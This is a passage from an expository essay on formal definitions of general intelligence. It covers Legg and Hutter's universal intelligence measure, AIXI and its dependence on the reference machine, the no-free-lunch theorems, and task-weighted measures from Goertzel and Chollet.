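Legg and Hutter model every task as a repeated exchange between an agent and an environment. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily weighted, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

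An agent's value in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect. Many researchers keep this total finite by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate. But a discount of 5% per step in effect stops an agent from planning more than about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks need longer plans. Legg and Hutter instead require that an environment never give more than 1 in total reward, so the value always lies between 0 and 1. They include every such environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate, even games of chance.

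There are infinitely many such environments, so a score over all computable environments cannot weight them equally. If each had the same positive weight, the weights would add up to infinity, and if each had a weight of zero, none would count. As Legg and Hutter put it, "we must weight some environments higher than others," so anyone who wants such a score has to decide which ones matter more.

One reason to choose a bias towards simplicity is that intelligent people already rely on it. Asked in a test to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. But the rule 2k + 2(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4) also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. The product of the brackets is zero for the first four values of k, so replacing the 2 in front of them with any other number gives another rule that fits, and there are infinitely many such rules. The person taking the test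 therefore needs a bias to give any answer, and the people who set it reward a bias towards simple rules.

Legg and Hutter measure an environment's simplicity by the length of its shortest description. The Kolmogorov complexity of an environment μ, written K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a short program, because a loop can print it. A long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

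The universal intelligence of an agent is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's value in that environment. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so a three-bit description gives a weight of 1/8. The formula multiplies each value by its weight, and Σ adds the results for all environments. The total, Υ (upsilon), also lies between 0 and 1, because the rules for writing programs keep the weights from adding up to more than 1.

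Deep Blue scores very badly on this measure because its one skill, chess, takes many bits to describe and so has a tiny weight. A basic program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. Legg and Hutter are unsure whether people would do so well compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is set up to handle input from human senses.

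The measure rewards sensible choices over lucky ones. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note, and by the thirteenth note any intelligent player says yes every time. But the player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. A game with an arbitrary exception like this generally takes more bits to describe than the same game without it, so the measure gives it less weight, and the intelligent player scores higher on average.

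Universal intelligence is a scale, and Legg and Hutter set no score at which a system becomes an AGI. A fly, a person and an agent that acts at random would all have some value of Υ. The fact that real systems fall short of the maximum is therefore no objection to the measure.

### AIXI, the highest scorer

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the maximum score, which he called AIXI. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could be its environment, discards those that conflict with what it has observed so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. It then calculates the weighted average reward for each possible course of action and takes the first action of the best one. After seeing 2, 4, 6, 8, it would keep both the rule that gives 10 and the polynomial that gives 58, but it would normally give much more weight to the rule that gives 10.

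No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program that produces a given output means ruling out all the shorter ones, and some of those never stop running. No general method can tell which programs will stop, so one that is still running might yet produce the right output. Even if someone supplied the lengths of all the shortest programs, AIXI's planning would take far too much computation.

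A program that cannot compute an answer outright can sometimes still reach it by revising its guess until, at some unknown point, it settles on the right one. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can find AIXI's choices even this way, though a program can do so for an agent whose expected reward falls short of AIXI's by some small fixed margin.

Legg and Hutter don't think this spoils the definition, which they distinguish from a practical test. They compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they defined it as one that passes a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. A fixed list of tasks for AGI has the same weakness.

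### How the reference machine lets domains back in

Legg and Hutter described universal intelligence as unbiased because it rests on computation and not on the values of any culture or species. They also acknowledged that the length of an environment's description, and so its weight in the measure, depends on the reference machine. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, compare reference machines to programming languages. A machine like Lisp, which is built around lists, would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly, and one like Prolog would give more weight to environments with logical rules. A developer could raise an agent's score fastest by improving its performance in the kind of environment the machine weights most.

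The choice of reference machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. Suppose agent A collects 0.8 of the possible reward in a maze and 0.4 in a card game, while agent B collects 0.4 in the maze and 0.8 in the card game. They do equally well everywhere else. On one reference machine, the shortest description of the maze is 2 bits long and that of the card game is 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32, and A scores higher. On another machine the lengths are swapped, so B scores higher.

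| Reference machine | Weight of maze | Weight of card game | A's score from the two | B's score from the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 2 bits, cards 5 bits | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.2125 | 0.125 |
| Maze 5 bits, cards 2 bits | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.2125 |

Agent A is more intelligent on the first machine and agent B on the second, though neither agent has changed.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how extreme the effect can be. His Proposition 1 states that for any environment, there is a reference machine that gives it half a unit of weight and gives all the others together as little as one likes. One can build such a machine by adding a rule to an ordinary universal machine so that the one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment. Every other program must start with a row of zeros, say ten, followed by the program that the ordinary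 machine would need. The new machine is still universal because it can do everything the old one could. But the chosen environment now has a weight of 1/2, and every other description is at least ten bits longer than before, so all the other environments together weigh less than a thousandth.

If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue scores close to the maximum. An agent that could learn everything except chess would score less than 0.001. Hibbard adds that on any reference machine, a finite number of environments determines almost all of the score. (He also proved that weighting environments evenly, in a finite version of the measure, can give every agent the same score.)

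### Why a constant difference can still matter

Legg and Hutter expected the choice among natural universal machines to matter little. Any universal machine can run another's programs by using a translator program. Switching machines therefore lengthens any description by at most the translator's fixed length, which Legg and Hutter thought would be small for reasonable machines. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as the usual attitude in the mathematics of description length, where researchers treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove theorems that hold for any choice.

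In the example of the maze and the card game, however, the machines never differ by more than three bits. Each bit doubles or halves a weight, so three bits amount to a factor of eight, which is enough to reverse the ranking. A theorem that holds up to a constant may leave open which of two agents ranks higher.

The reply works better for prediction. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence, its number of mistakes is at most proportional to the length of the sequence's description, so changing the reference machine adds only a limited number of mistakes. A predictor with an odd reference machine may expect a run of zeros to turn into ones, but it can correct itself because it sees the next digit whatever it predicted.

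Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, identifies two limits even here. First, agreement in the long run gives no reason to expect an eleventh zero after the first ten. The program that prints zeros forever is shorter in Python than one that switches to ones after the tenth, but it could be longer in a language with different basic operations. Second, the guarantee covers only Solomonoff's own method, which no computer can carry out, so real machines would have to use a computable substitute. Any such substitute gives zero probability to some computable sequence, as Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 with the same trick of writing down opposites. Two substitutes may give zero probability to different sequences, and then the same evidence can make them disagree more.

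An agent that acts has a further problem, because it sees only the results of what it does. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic prior" from any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. They choose a reference machine that gives a very short description to one environment, which behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. AIXI on this machine follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. While it follows the policy, it never finds out whether departing would really end its rewards, so no amount of experience weakens its belief. For example, if the policy predicts one binary digit in three correctly, AIXI will keep following it, although random guessing would get half of them right.

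It follows that AIXI with one reference machine can score close to the lowest possible universal intelligence on another. On some reference machines, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. *Bad Universal Priors* also describes an indifference prior, which gives an agent with a finite lifetime no reason to prefer any action over another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that prevents a version of AIXI with limited time and memory from acting. Hutter, who invented AIXI, concedes with Leike that it has no equivalent of the guarantee for prediction and that it is a theory of intelligence relative to a reference machine.

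Exploration can partly repair the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it currently seems, and acts on it for a while. But Leike and Hutter point out that one agent designed to approach the best possible rewards on any reference machine has to try actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Exploration also does not fix the measure Υ, whose weights still depend on the reference machine.

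### The search for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter call the machines behind these results unnatural, so an obvious response is to require a natural one. Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but proved that the ranking he wanted does not exist. Another proposal is to require short translators to and from some standard machine, but this only moves the problem to choosing the standard.

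Requiring short translators might not exclude every bad machine either. A dogmatic machine can make AIXI follow a given policy unless it expects less than 1% of the maximum reward. By Leike and Hutter's figures, such a machine needs at most about seven extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. If the policy is simple, the translator in the other direction can also be short.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests looking for a natural way of encoding programs, since choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing an encoding and people have clearer intuitions about encodings. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), Solomonoff found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information, and he considered subjectivity a desirable and necessary feature of the theory. The same paper proposes the universe itself as the reference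 machine, which may be objective but would favour whatever is easy to describe in terms of our physics. Hibbard openly accepts such a bias. He would write environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, partly because this makes them more like the physical world. Goertzel later revised the measure so that its user specifies which environments count.

Legg and Veness provide some practical reassurance about dependence on the reference machine. They built a test that draws random environments from a programming language with only eight basic symbols, and ran agents on it ranging from one that acted at random to an approximation of AIXI. In long runs the agents finished in the expected order. The results stayed broadly the same when they changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape or swapped the order of rewards and observations. But these were small changes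 to a single language, and Legg and Veness still called this dependence perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure.

The measure probably ranks a flexible learner above a chess program on any machine that a programmer would choose without trying to rig the result. But it does not provide a neutral ranking of two broad agents with different strengths, such as a person and a mind with a thousand limbs.

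### Reserving the name for the wider sense

Some writers think "AGI" should mean more than human breadth. Yampolskiy imagines a company that announces a human-level AI. A customer asks the AI to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number. It fails at both, and the company explains that most people would fail too. Yampolskiy distinguishes such a system from AGI, which he defines as an agent that can learn anything another agent can learn.

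He argues that people do not meet that definition because narrow AI can already do things that no unaided human could learn to do. His examples include estimating what a speaker's face looks like from their voice, recovering passwords from the sound of typing, and telling someone's age and sex from an image of their retina. He concludes that humans are not general intelligences and that researchers are wrong to equate AGI with human-level AI.

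The examples are good evidence that human learning has limits, but they don't settle how to use the word "general". The human-breadth definition is compatible with all of them, since it never implied that people can learn everything. The wider sense also doesn't need the name AGI, which Gubrud had already used for machines that could do human work. Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, uses a separate word, "universality", for an ability that extends to any task one could practically tackle in our universe.

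If people fall short of Yampolskiy's definition because they can't learn everything learnable, so does every computer program, which is a bigger problem. Legg proved that every program that predicts sequences fails on some sequence that another program predicts perfectly, so another agent can always learn something that it can't. Yampolskiy also describes AGI as covering whatever is efficiently learnable, but this doesn't exclude such sequences. Producing one takes little more computation than making the predictions themselves, and Legg notes that his results carry over to measures of complexity that include time and memory.

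Yampolskiy suggests that an AI could escape the no-free-lunch theorems by containing many algorithms and choosing between them. However, a collection of algorithms with a rule for choosing between them is itself an algorithm, so the theorems still apply.

He also equates AGI with superintelligence, and infers "from definitions" that the step from one to the other will be sudden. If AGI already means a system that can do everything learnable, there is no further step to take. But people who disagree about the speed of progress want to know how long it will take to get from a system with human breadth to one that far surpasses people, and they can't infer that from a definition.

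Drawing on Legg's definition of intelligence, Yampolskiy claims that a single agent with all the separate abilities of 2020's AI would on average outperform any individual person across all possible problems. But Legg and Hutter's measure is a weighted average that favours problems with short descriptions. Which problems have short descriptions depends on the reference machine, so whether the combined agent beats a person depends on it too.

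## The argument that any capable intelligence must be biased

The usual objection to the strong sense is that an intelligence which favoured no domain could not do anything useful. People often compress it into "learning requires bias", but it has several steps:

1. A capable intelligence does well on problems it has not met before, and it has only finite data and finite computing resources.
2. A system without a bias does no better than chance on cases it has not seen.
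3. A system with finite resources does better on some problems than on others.
4. Any capable intelligence is therefore biased towards some problems.
5. An intelligence that is biased towards some problems is not general in the strong sense.
6. Therefore, no capable intelligence is general in the strong sense.

Either premise 2 or premise 3 would be enough to reach step 4. A computer with unlimited time and memory would still have to guess about cases it had not seen. A system that had seen every case might still run out of time or memory using what it had seen. The standard support for premise 2 is the no-free-lunch theorems. Premise 3 rests on physics and on the difficulty of certain computations.

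### Why every learner gets the same average

Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner with no preferences cannot predict an unseen case. Wolpert (1996) turned this into a comparison between learners in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proving, loosely speaking, that for any two learning algorithms, each outperforms the other on equally many possible problems. He counted only errors on cases outside the training data, since a learner can get the rest right by remembering them.

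For example, suppose a lodger wants to know when her shower will run hot. She thinks it might depend on three things: whether it is morning or evening, whether it is a weekday or the weekend, and whether the neighbour downstairs is at home. That makes 2³ = 8 situations, and suppose that in each one the water is either always hot or always cold. She has tried five of them, and the water ran hot whenever the neighbour was out and cold whenever he was in. Each of the other three could turn out hot or cold, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to complete her record.

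If she expects the pattern to continue, one of the eight completions makes all three of her predictions right. Three completions make two of them right, three make one right, and one makes none right. Her average is (3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 8 = 1.5 out of 3, which is what she could expect from tossing a coin. Her flatmate, who expects the pattern to reverse, also averages 1.5, as does anyone else, whatever they predict.

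Now suppose the pattern has a 1/2 probability of continuing in all three situations, and each of the other seven completions has a probability of 1/14. The lodger makes three correct predictions in the first case and a total of nine across the other seven, so she can expect 3 × 1/2 + 9 × 1/14 ≈ 2.14 correct predictions. Her flatmate makes none in the first case and a total of twelve across the other seven, so he can expect 12 × 1/14 ≈ 0.86.

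| Predictions that follow the pattern | Expected number right, all completions equally likely | Expected number right, pattern has probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.5 | 2.14 |
| Two | 1.5 | 1.71 |
| One | 1.5 | 1.29 |
| None | 1.5 | 0.86 |

Even sophisticated methods do no better when results are averaged equally over all possible problems. Data scientists often choose between learning algorithms by cross-validation. They hold back part of the data, train each algorithm on the rest, and keep the one that makes the fewest errors on the held-back part. Wolpert compared this with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the algorithm that makes the most errors. Over all possible problems, anti-cross-validation wins as often as cross-validation. Yet, as Wolpert admits in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), it is hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer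 anti-cross-validation, or even to construct a problem on which it wins.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search, where the task is to find the best of many options by trying them one at a time. A company that tests mixtures of chemicals to find the best drug has a problem of this kind. For any two search algorithms a₁ and a₂:

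Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

In this equation, f is a function that gives each option its value, m is the number of different options the algorithm has tried, and d is the list of values it has found. P is the probability that the algorithm finds exactly that list, and Σ adds up the probabilities for every possible function. Because the totals are equal, the two algorithms do equally well on average by any measure of success that depends only on d. Someone looking for the top of a hill does as well on average by walking downhill as by walking uphill, because in almost all of the landscapes in the average, the height of one spot does not help predict the height of the next. The theorem does not account for how long an algorithm takes to decide what to try.

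### The same result for agents that act

Hibbard's Proposition 2 extends the result to agents, whose actions affect what happens to them. It replaces Legg and Hutter's infinite collection of environments with a finite one. Each environment is a table with a fixed number of states. For every state and action, the table lists the agent's reward, its observation and the next state. Hibbard weighted all tables of the same size equally and required that no environment ever be in the same state twice. Under these conditions, every agent has the same measured intelligence, which equals the average of the possible rewards. If the possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, every agent scores 0.5, even one that acts at random.

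The proof pairs up environments. For any entry in a table, such as the reward for pressing the left button in state 12, each environment in which the reward is 1 has a twin that is identical except that the reward is 0. An agent behaves the same way in both twins until it presses that button in state 12, because nothing before that point differs. So whatever the agent does, it receives each possible reward in equally many environments. Without the condition on states, the agent might return to state 12, remember that the left button gave a reward of 1, and press it again.

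Hibbard points out that the physical universe also meets this condition, since by the second law of thermodynamics it never returns exactly to an earlier state. People learn anyway, because new situations resemble old ones and tend to turn out in similar ways. In an evenly weighted collection of tables, however, the past carries no information about the future, even when situations are similar. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure of intelligence has to give more weight to environments in which agents can predict the future from the past.

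### What finite resources rule out

Premise 3 does not depend on averages. Goertzel and Monroe (2017), in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, argue that any system with finite resources will be better at some things than at others. According to quantum theory and special relativity, a system can process only a limited amount of information in a given space and time with a given amount of energy, so if current physics is even roughly right, every real system has finite resources. They conclude that a totally general intelligence is in this sense a fiction, "though perhaps a useful mathematical fiction".

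For example, a machine with a million bits of memory can store the answers to a million unrelated yes-or-no questions, but not to two million. It can answer more only if some of the answers are related, so that it can work them out from others. It will then do better on questions with patterns it can use.

Time is just as limited. An agent that can take any of ten actions at each step has 10¹²⁰ possible plans for the next 120 steps. Hibbard cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history. Good planners use clues to avoid checking every plan, as when a chess player abandons a line that loses the queen, but in the worst case there are no clues. For example, a lock with a 120-digit code might open only when every digit is right and otherwise give no response. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal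 Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) calls such problems "needle in a haystack" problems. If the code is equally likely to be any of N possibilities, every search method needs (N + 1)/2 tries on average.

The lock's code is hidden, but some problems are infeasible for finite minds even when all the rules are public. One example is reversing the secure hash described in the case for human-like breadth. Only a program that already stores the original string could feasibly do this. For a random string of 1,024 bits, any other mind would have about 10³⁰⁸ candidates to search and no method much better than trying them all.

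The hash shows that no finite mind is the best at everything, but it is weaker evidence that finite minds must favour particular subjects. The program that stores the string has learned nothing and can do nothing else. Every finite mind without the stored string fails, whether it specialises in cryptography or poetry, so the failure doesn't show which subjects any of them learns more easily.

Goertzel and Monroe also argue that human intelligence is biased toward some subjects. People are much cleverer in three dimensions than they would be in seventeen, and most are better at seduction than at factoring large numbers. They trace such biases to evolution, which shaped human minds for dealing with other people in a shared physical setting. More generally, they propose that a system with limited resources can be intelligent in a complex environment only if its internal workings share many of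 the environment's large-scale patterns. One of their examples is hierarchy, which they find both in the human brain and in our part of the universe.

If this argument is right, an efficient mind has to suit the kind of world it lives in, but that kind of world may be very broad. Languages, living bodies and companies all have hierarchies, so a mind that handles hierarchies well has an advantage in many subjects.

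### Whether the even average matters

Premise 2 relies on an average that gives equal weight to every possible problem, including a vast number that nobody will ever meet. Suppose a learner must assign one of two labels to each input, and each input has 20 yes-or-no features. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, so there are 2¹˒⁰⁴⁸˒⁵⁷⁶ ways to label them. Fewer than 2¹˒⁰⁰⁰ of these labellings can be described in under 1,000 bits, and almost all the others are as patternless as a list of coin tosses.

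Averaging evenly amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021). Under that assumption, the next label is still fifty-fifty however many examples a learner has seen. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, observe that after a thousand years of blue skies, someone who assumed this would think a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) concludes that learning is possible only if one excludes such artificial cases. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, adds that an AGI only has to perform well in our universe, not in universes that lack its regularities.

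Wolpert uses an even distribution of problems as a tool for comparing algorithms. He does not believe that real problems follow one, and denies that his theorems advocate it. He argues that knowing the distribution is uneven doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use. In the lodger's case, if the completion in which the pattern reverses had probability 1/2, her flatmate could expect 2.14 correct predictions and she could expect only 0.86. But if we give each of the eight completions probability 1/2 in turn and average the results, everyone's expected score is again 1.5. Wolpert and Macready likewise insist that the existence of structure in a problem does not by itself justify choosing a particular algorithm. The user has to know what the structure is and choose an algorithm that uses it.

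Some uneven distributions do not help at all. For the 120-digit lock, the distribution over functions is very uneven, since only functions with a single winning option could describe the lock. But if all the codes are equally likely, every search method still takes the same time on average.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert's averaging evenly over distributions needs a defence just as averaging evenly over problems does. They also see little reason to believe that the universe has an objective probability of producing one learning problem rather than another. They argue that Wolpert has to justify his weights before he can claim that all algorithms are equivalent, and that he has not done so.

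They retain a weaker conclusion that does not depend on any weights. For every algorithm that learns from data alone, there is a situation where it does badly and another algorithm does well. If the pattern reverses, for example, the lodger gets everything wrong while her flatmate gets everything right. Sterkenburg and Grünwald treat Putnam's 1963 proof about sequences, which uses the same technique as Legg's, as another instance. A modest form of Premise 2 therefore holds. A learner that works from data alone needs an inductive bias, and this bias will make it fail at something another learner could have learned.

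### Methods that ask for their assumptions

Some people have inferred from the theorems that no learning method is better justified than another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald disagree, because many standard methods require a model as well as data, such as a set of candidate rules that the user thinks worth trying. One basic method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the data. If the examples come independently from a single source, the error rate of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln k / (2n)) on average, where k is the number of candidates and n is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, this average gap is at most about 6 percentage points for 1,000 candidates and about 8 for a million.

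A method that picked the candidate with the most errors would approach the worst rule in the set instead of the best. So anyone who has reason to trust the set also has reason to prefer the ordinary method. But if the set contains no good rule, the ordinary method will pick a bad one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the guarantee does not justify the choice of set. Defending that choice requires further assumptions and eventually leads to David Hume's question of why the past should be a guide to the future.

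Wolpert thinks that researchers read too much into such guarantees. Many of them concern the error rate over all cases that might come up, including those in the training data. If most of the lodger's future showers fall in the five situations she has tried, she can achieve a low error rate by relying on her record alone, though she can learn nothing from it about the other three. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that in practice the error rate over all cases is often almost the same as the rate over new ones. Wolpert had already rejected the conclusion that one algorithm is therefore better than another on new cases, unless one adds an assumption about which problems are likely.

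The guarantee and the theorems can both be true. When the labels have no pattern, almost any candidate rule is wrong about half the time on new cases. The method then satisfies the guarantee by doing nearly as well as the best candidate, but the best candidate is hardly better than random guessing.

These methods matter for the strong sense because their bias is not built in. The same procedure can learn about showers from one set of rules and about tumours from another. Someone still has to supply the set, and a system that chose its own would again be learning from data alone, so it would fail in some situations. But its bias could be very broad. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a guarantee for a simple version of cross-validation, which trains m algorithms on half of n examples and keeps the one that does best on the other half. On average, its error rate exceeds that of the best of these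 algorithms by at most √(ln m / n). A system could contain a thousand algorithms, each with a bias that suits a different subject. Given a thousand examples from an unidentified subject, its error rate would on average be at most about 8 percentage points higher than that of the best algorithm.

### From some bias to a domain bias

The argument's most serious weakness is the phrase "biased towards some problems" in steps 4 and 5, which covers both a preference for regular problems over random ones and a preference for chess over grammar. Only the second, a domain bias, clearly conflicts with the strong sense. The no-free-lunch theorems show at most that a learner needs some inductive bias. Premise 3 adds that a finite system's performance will be uneven, but not that the unevenness must follow the boundaries between subjects.

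Lattimore and Hutter base their reply to the theorems on this distinction. They note that people often cite the theorems to argue that every algorithm must suit a particular domain. They instead propose a general preference for simple rules, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, and call it universal because it favours no class of structured problems over another.

Lattimore and Hutter first prove that if simpler problems are more likely, as they are under Solomonoff's prior, then some algorithm does better than chance on unseen cases once the number of possible inputs is large enough. The proof relies only on the case where every training example has the label 1, in which the algorithm guesses 1 for the rest. The rule "always 1" is so simple that its probability stays above a fixed level however many inputs there are, so this guess is right often enough to give the algorithm an advantage.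 The advantage may be tiny, and they call the result "extremely weak".

They also describe an algorithm that picks the simplest labelling that fits its training examples. If the examples are varied and make up a small share of a large number of cases, the algorithm's error rate on the other cases is at most about 2K/t, leaving out some constants. Here K is the length in bits of the true rule's description, and t is the number of examples. For a rule that takes 500 bits to describe, 100,000 examples bring the limit down to about 1%. The limit depends on the length of the rule's description and not on its subject, so equally complex rules about showers, tumours and verbs have the same limit.

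A learner needs varied examples to find the right rule. Lattimore and Hutter imagine 16 inputs, the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, and label each one with its first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight, all labelled 0, will probably conclude that the label is always 0 and get the other eight wrong. If coin tosses determine which examples it sees, it will very likely find the right rule.

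Wolpert objects that work of this kind simply assumes a particular prior. Lattimore and Hutter agree that simplicity is an assumption. Wolpert's objection matters if one wants to justify learning without assuming anything about the world. But the argument against the strong sense also requires that the assumption favour particular domains.

Solomonoff's method assumes that rules with short descriptions are more likely. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* understates this assumption when it describes the method as requiring only some structure in the environment, of no specified type. The actual assumption is more specific, since a world in which patterns hold for five cases and then reverse also has structure.

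A preference for simplicity also has limits. No computer can carry out Lattimore and Hutter's algorithm exactly, though they suggest approximating it with ordinary compression programs. What counts as simple depends on the reference machine, so nobody has shown that the preference is perfectly neutral between domains.

Assuming that simpler problems are more likely also helps less with search than with prediction. Everitt and colleagues proved that even under this assumption, the average time needed to find the best option grows in proportion to the number of options, whatever the search method. This is because a single good option hidden among many can be simple to describe but hard to find. A 120-digit code, for example, is one of 10¹²⁰ possibilities but takes only about 400 bits to write down. The proportion may be tiny, however. For a search program 100 bits long, the proof guarantees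 only that the search will cover about one option in 2¹⁰⁰. Everitt and colleagues therefore see little reason for pessimism about search in practice.

A domain bias may still be worth having. *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence* (Hansen, 2017) imagines an AI that learns to follow driving directions from a teacher who occasionally assumes that parallel streets meet. The best agent for this teacher would spend time working out which geometry each set of directions assumed. On real roads this effort would be wasted, since people almost never give such directions. Hansen concludes that developers who want an AI for human tasks should give it biases as close as possible to those of humans. The example makes a good case that narrower assumptions save time and data. It does not show that a system with broader assumptions would be incapable, and experiments would be needed to measure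 how much slower it would be.

### The result for each meaning of "no bias"

If "no bias" means that every possible problem counts equally, the argument succeeds. No system does better than chance by this standard, so no capable intelligence can meet it. But the standard is of little use for comparing minds, because a genius and someone pressing buttons at random would get the same score.

Supporters of the strong sense usually allow a preference for simplicity, which supplies the bias that learning requires, so the no-free-lunch theorems are no objection to that position. Finite resources are a more serious difficulty, because real systems can only approximate Solomonoff's method or AIXI, and their shortcuts will work better on some problems than on others. The argument does not establish how large these differences must be, or whether they will favour whole subjects. The choice of reference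 machine is also a problem, but it affects the meaning of "favours no domain" more than whether a capable system is possible.

"No bias" can also mean the ability to learn anything computable, given unlimited time, memory and data. Premise 3 is irrelevant to this definition, which sets resource limits aside. So is the even average, because a system can qualify even if it learns some things far more slowly than others. But Legg proved that no computer program can have this ability. The philosopher Gordon Belot, whose results Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, considered several standards of success in predicting sequences. He proved that, by those standards, any computable method has a rival that succeeds wherever it does and in other cases too, so no computable method is the most general.

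## Definitions that state which tasks count

If no computable method is the most general, anyone who calls a system general needs to say which tasks they mean. Several researchers have therefore included a task distribution in their definitions, which specifies which tasks count and how much each one counts. They give up the strong sense of "general", since a distribution that gives chess more weight than grammar favours chess, but they hope to gain a kind of generality that people can measure.

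### Weights on goals and environments

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence weights each environment by the length of its shortest program. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, wanted a measure closer to people and practical AI systems, which he thought combine some universality with some specialisation. His "pragmatic general intelligence" is an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, relative to prior distributions over both. A simplified reconstruction, in the style of Legg and Hutter's formula, is:

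PGI(π) = Σ w(g, μ) V(π, g, μ)

Here π is the agent, g is a goal and μ is an environment. V(π, g, μ) measures, from 0 to 1, how fully the agent achieves that goal in that environment. The weight w(g, μ) is how much that pair of goal and environment counts. The user chooses the weights, which add up to 1.

Suppose a campsite needs a worker for three tasks. Agent A is excellent at cooking but nearly useless at the other two, while agent B is mediocre at all three.

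| | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Mending tents | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Guiding walks | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Units of computing used | | 1 | 4 |
| Total per unit of computing | | 0.50 | 0.125 |

The two agents tie at 0.50. If the campsite stops serving dinner and the weights become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, A falls to 0.26 and B stays at 0.50. The last row shows Goertzel's second measure, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", which adjusts the score for the computing resources an agent uses. With the original weights, B does as well as A but uses four times the computing, so its adjusted score is a quarter of A's.

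Goertzel also proposed measuring a system's degree of generality, to distinguish general from narrow AI rigorously. One such measure could be how evenly an agent's score comes from different tasks. Cooking supplies 90% of A's total but only half of B's. Entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread, can convert these shares into an effective number of tasks. The number is 1 if the whole score comes from one task and 3 if it comes equally from three. It is about 1.5 for A and about 2.8 for B. An agent that scored 0.01 at everything would also get 2.8, so this measure of breadth doesn't depend on how well the agent performs.

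The result depends on how the tasks are divided, even if the agents stay the same. Suppose the campsite lists nine dishes as separate tasks and divides the weight for cooking equally among them. Both agents still total 0.50, but A's effective number of tasks rises to about 10.7 and B's to only 8.4. A, the cook, now appears to be the more general agent.

Goertzel specifies the form of the measure but leaves the weights open. He describes how to estimate his quantities by observing a real system in a real environment, which could help show which goals come up and how often. But a goal can be important even if it rarely comes up. For example, a campsite owner may refuse to hire anyone who can't put out a fire, even if the site has only one fire in ten years.

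### Learning within the human range

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) also limits intelligence to a stated scope of tasks, but he measures how efficiently a system learns rather than how much it achieves. He ranks systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by searching every possible game doesn't generalise at all, because no position is new to it. An image classifier that can tell cats from dogs in new photographs shows local generalisation. A robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would show broad generalisation, because it could handle situations its makers did not foresee within one field of activity. Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet thought only humans, and possibly some other animals, had it.

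He insists that a task should be new to the system's developers as well as to the system. If an engineer works out the answer to a puzzle and writes it into a program, the program's success shows the engineer's intelligence.

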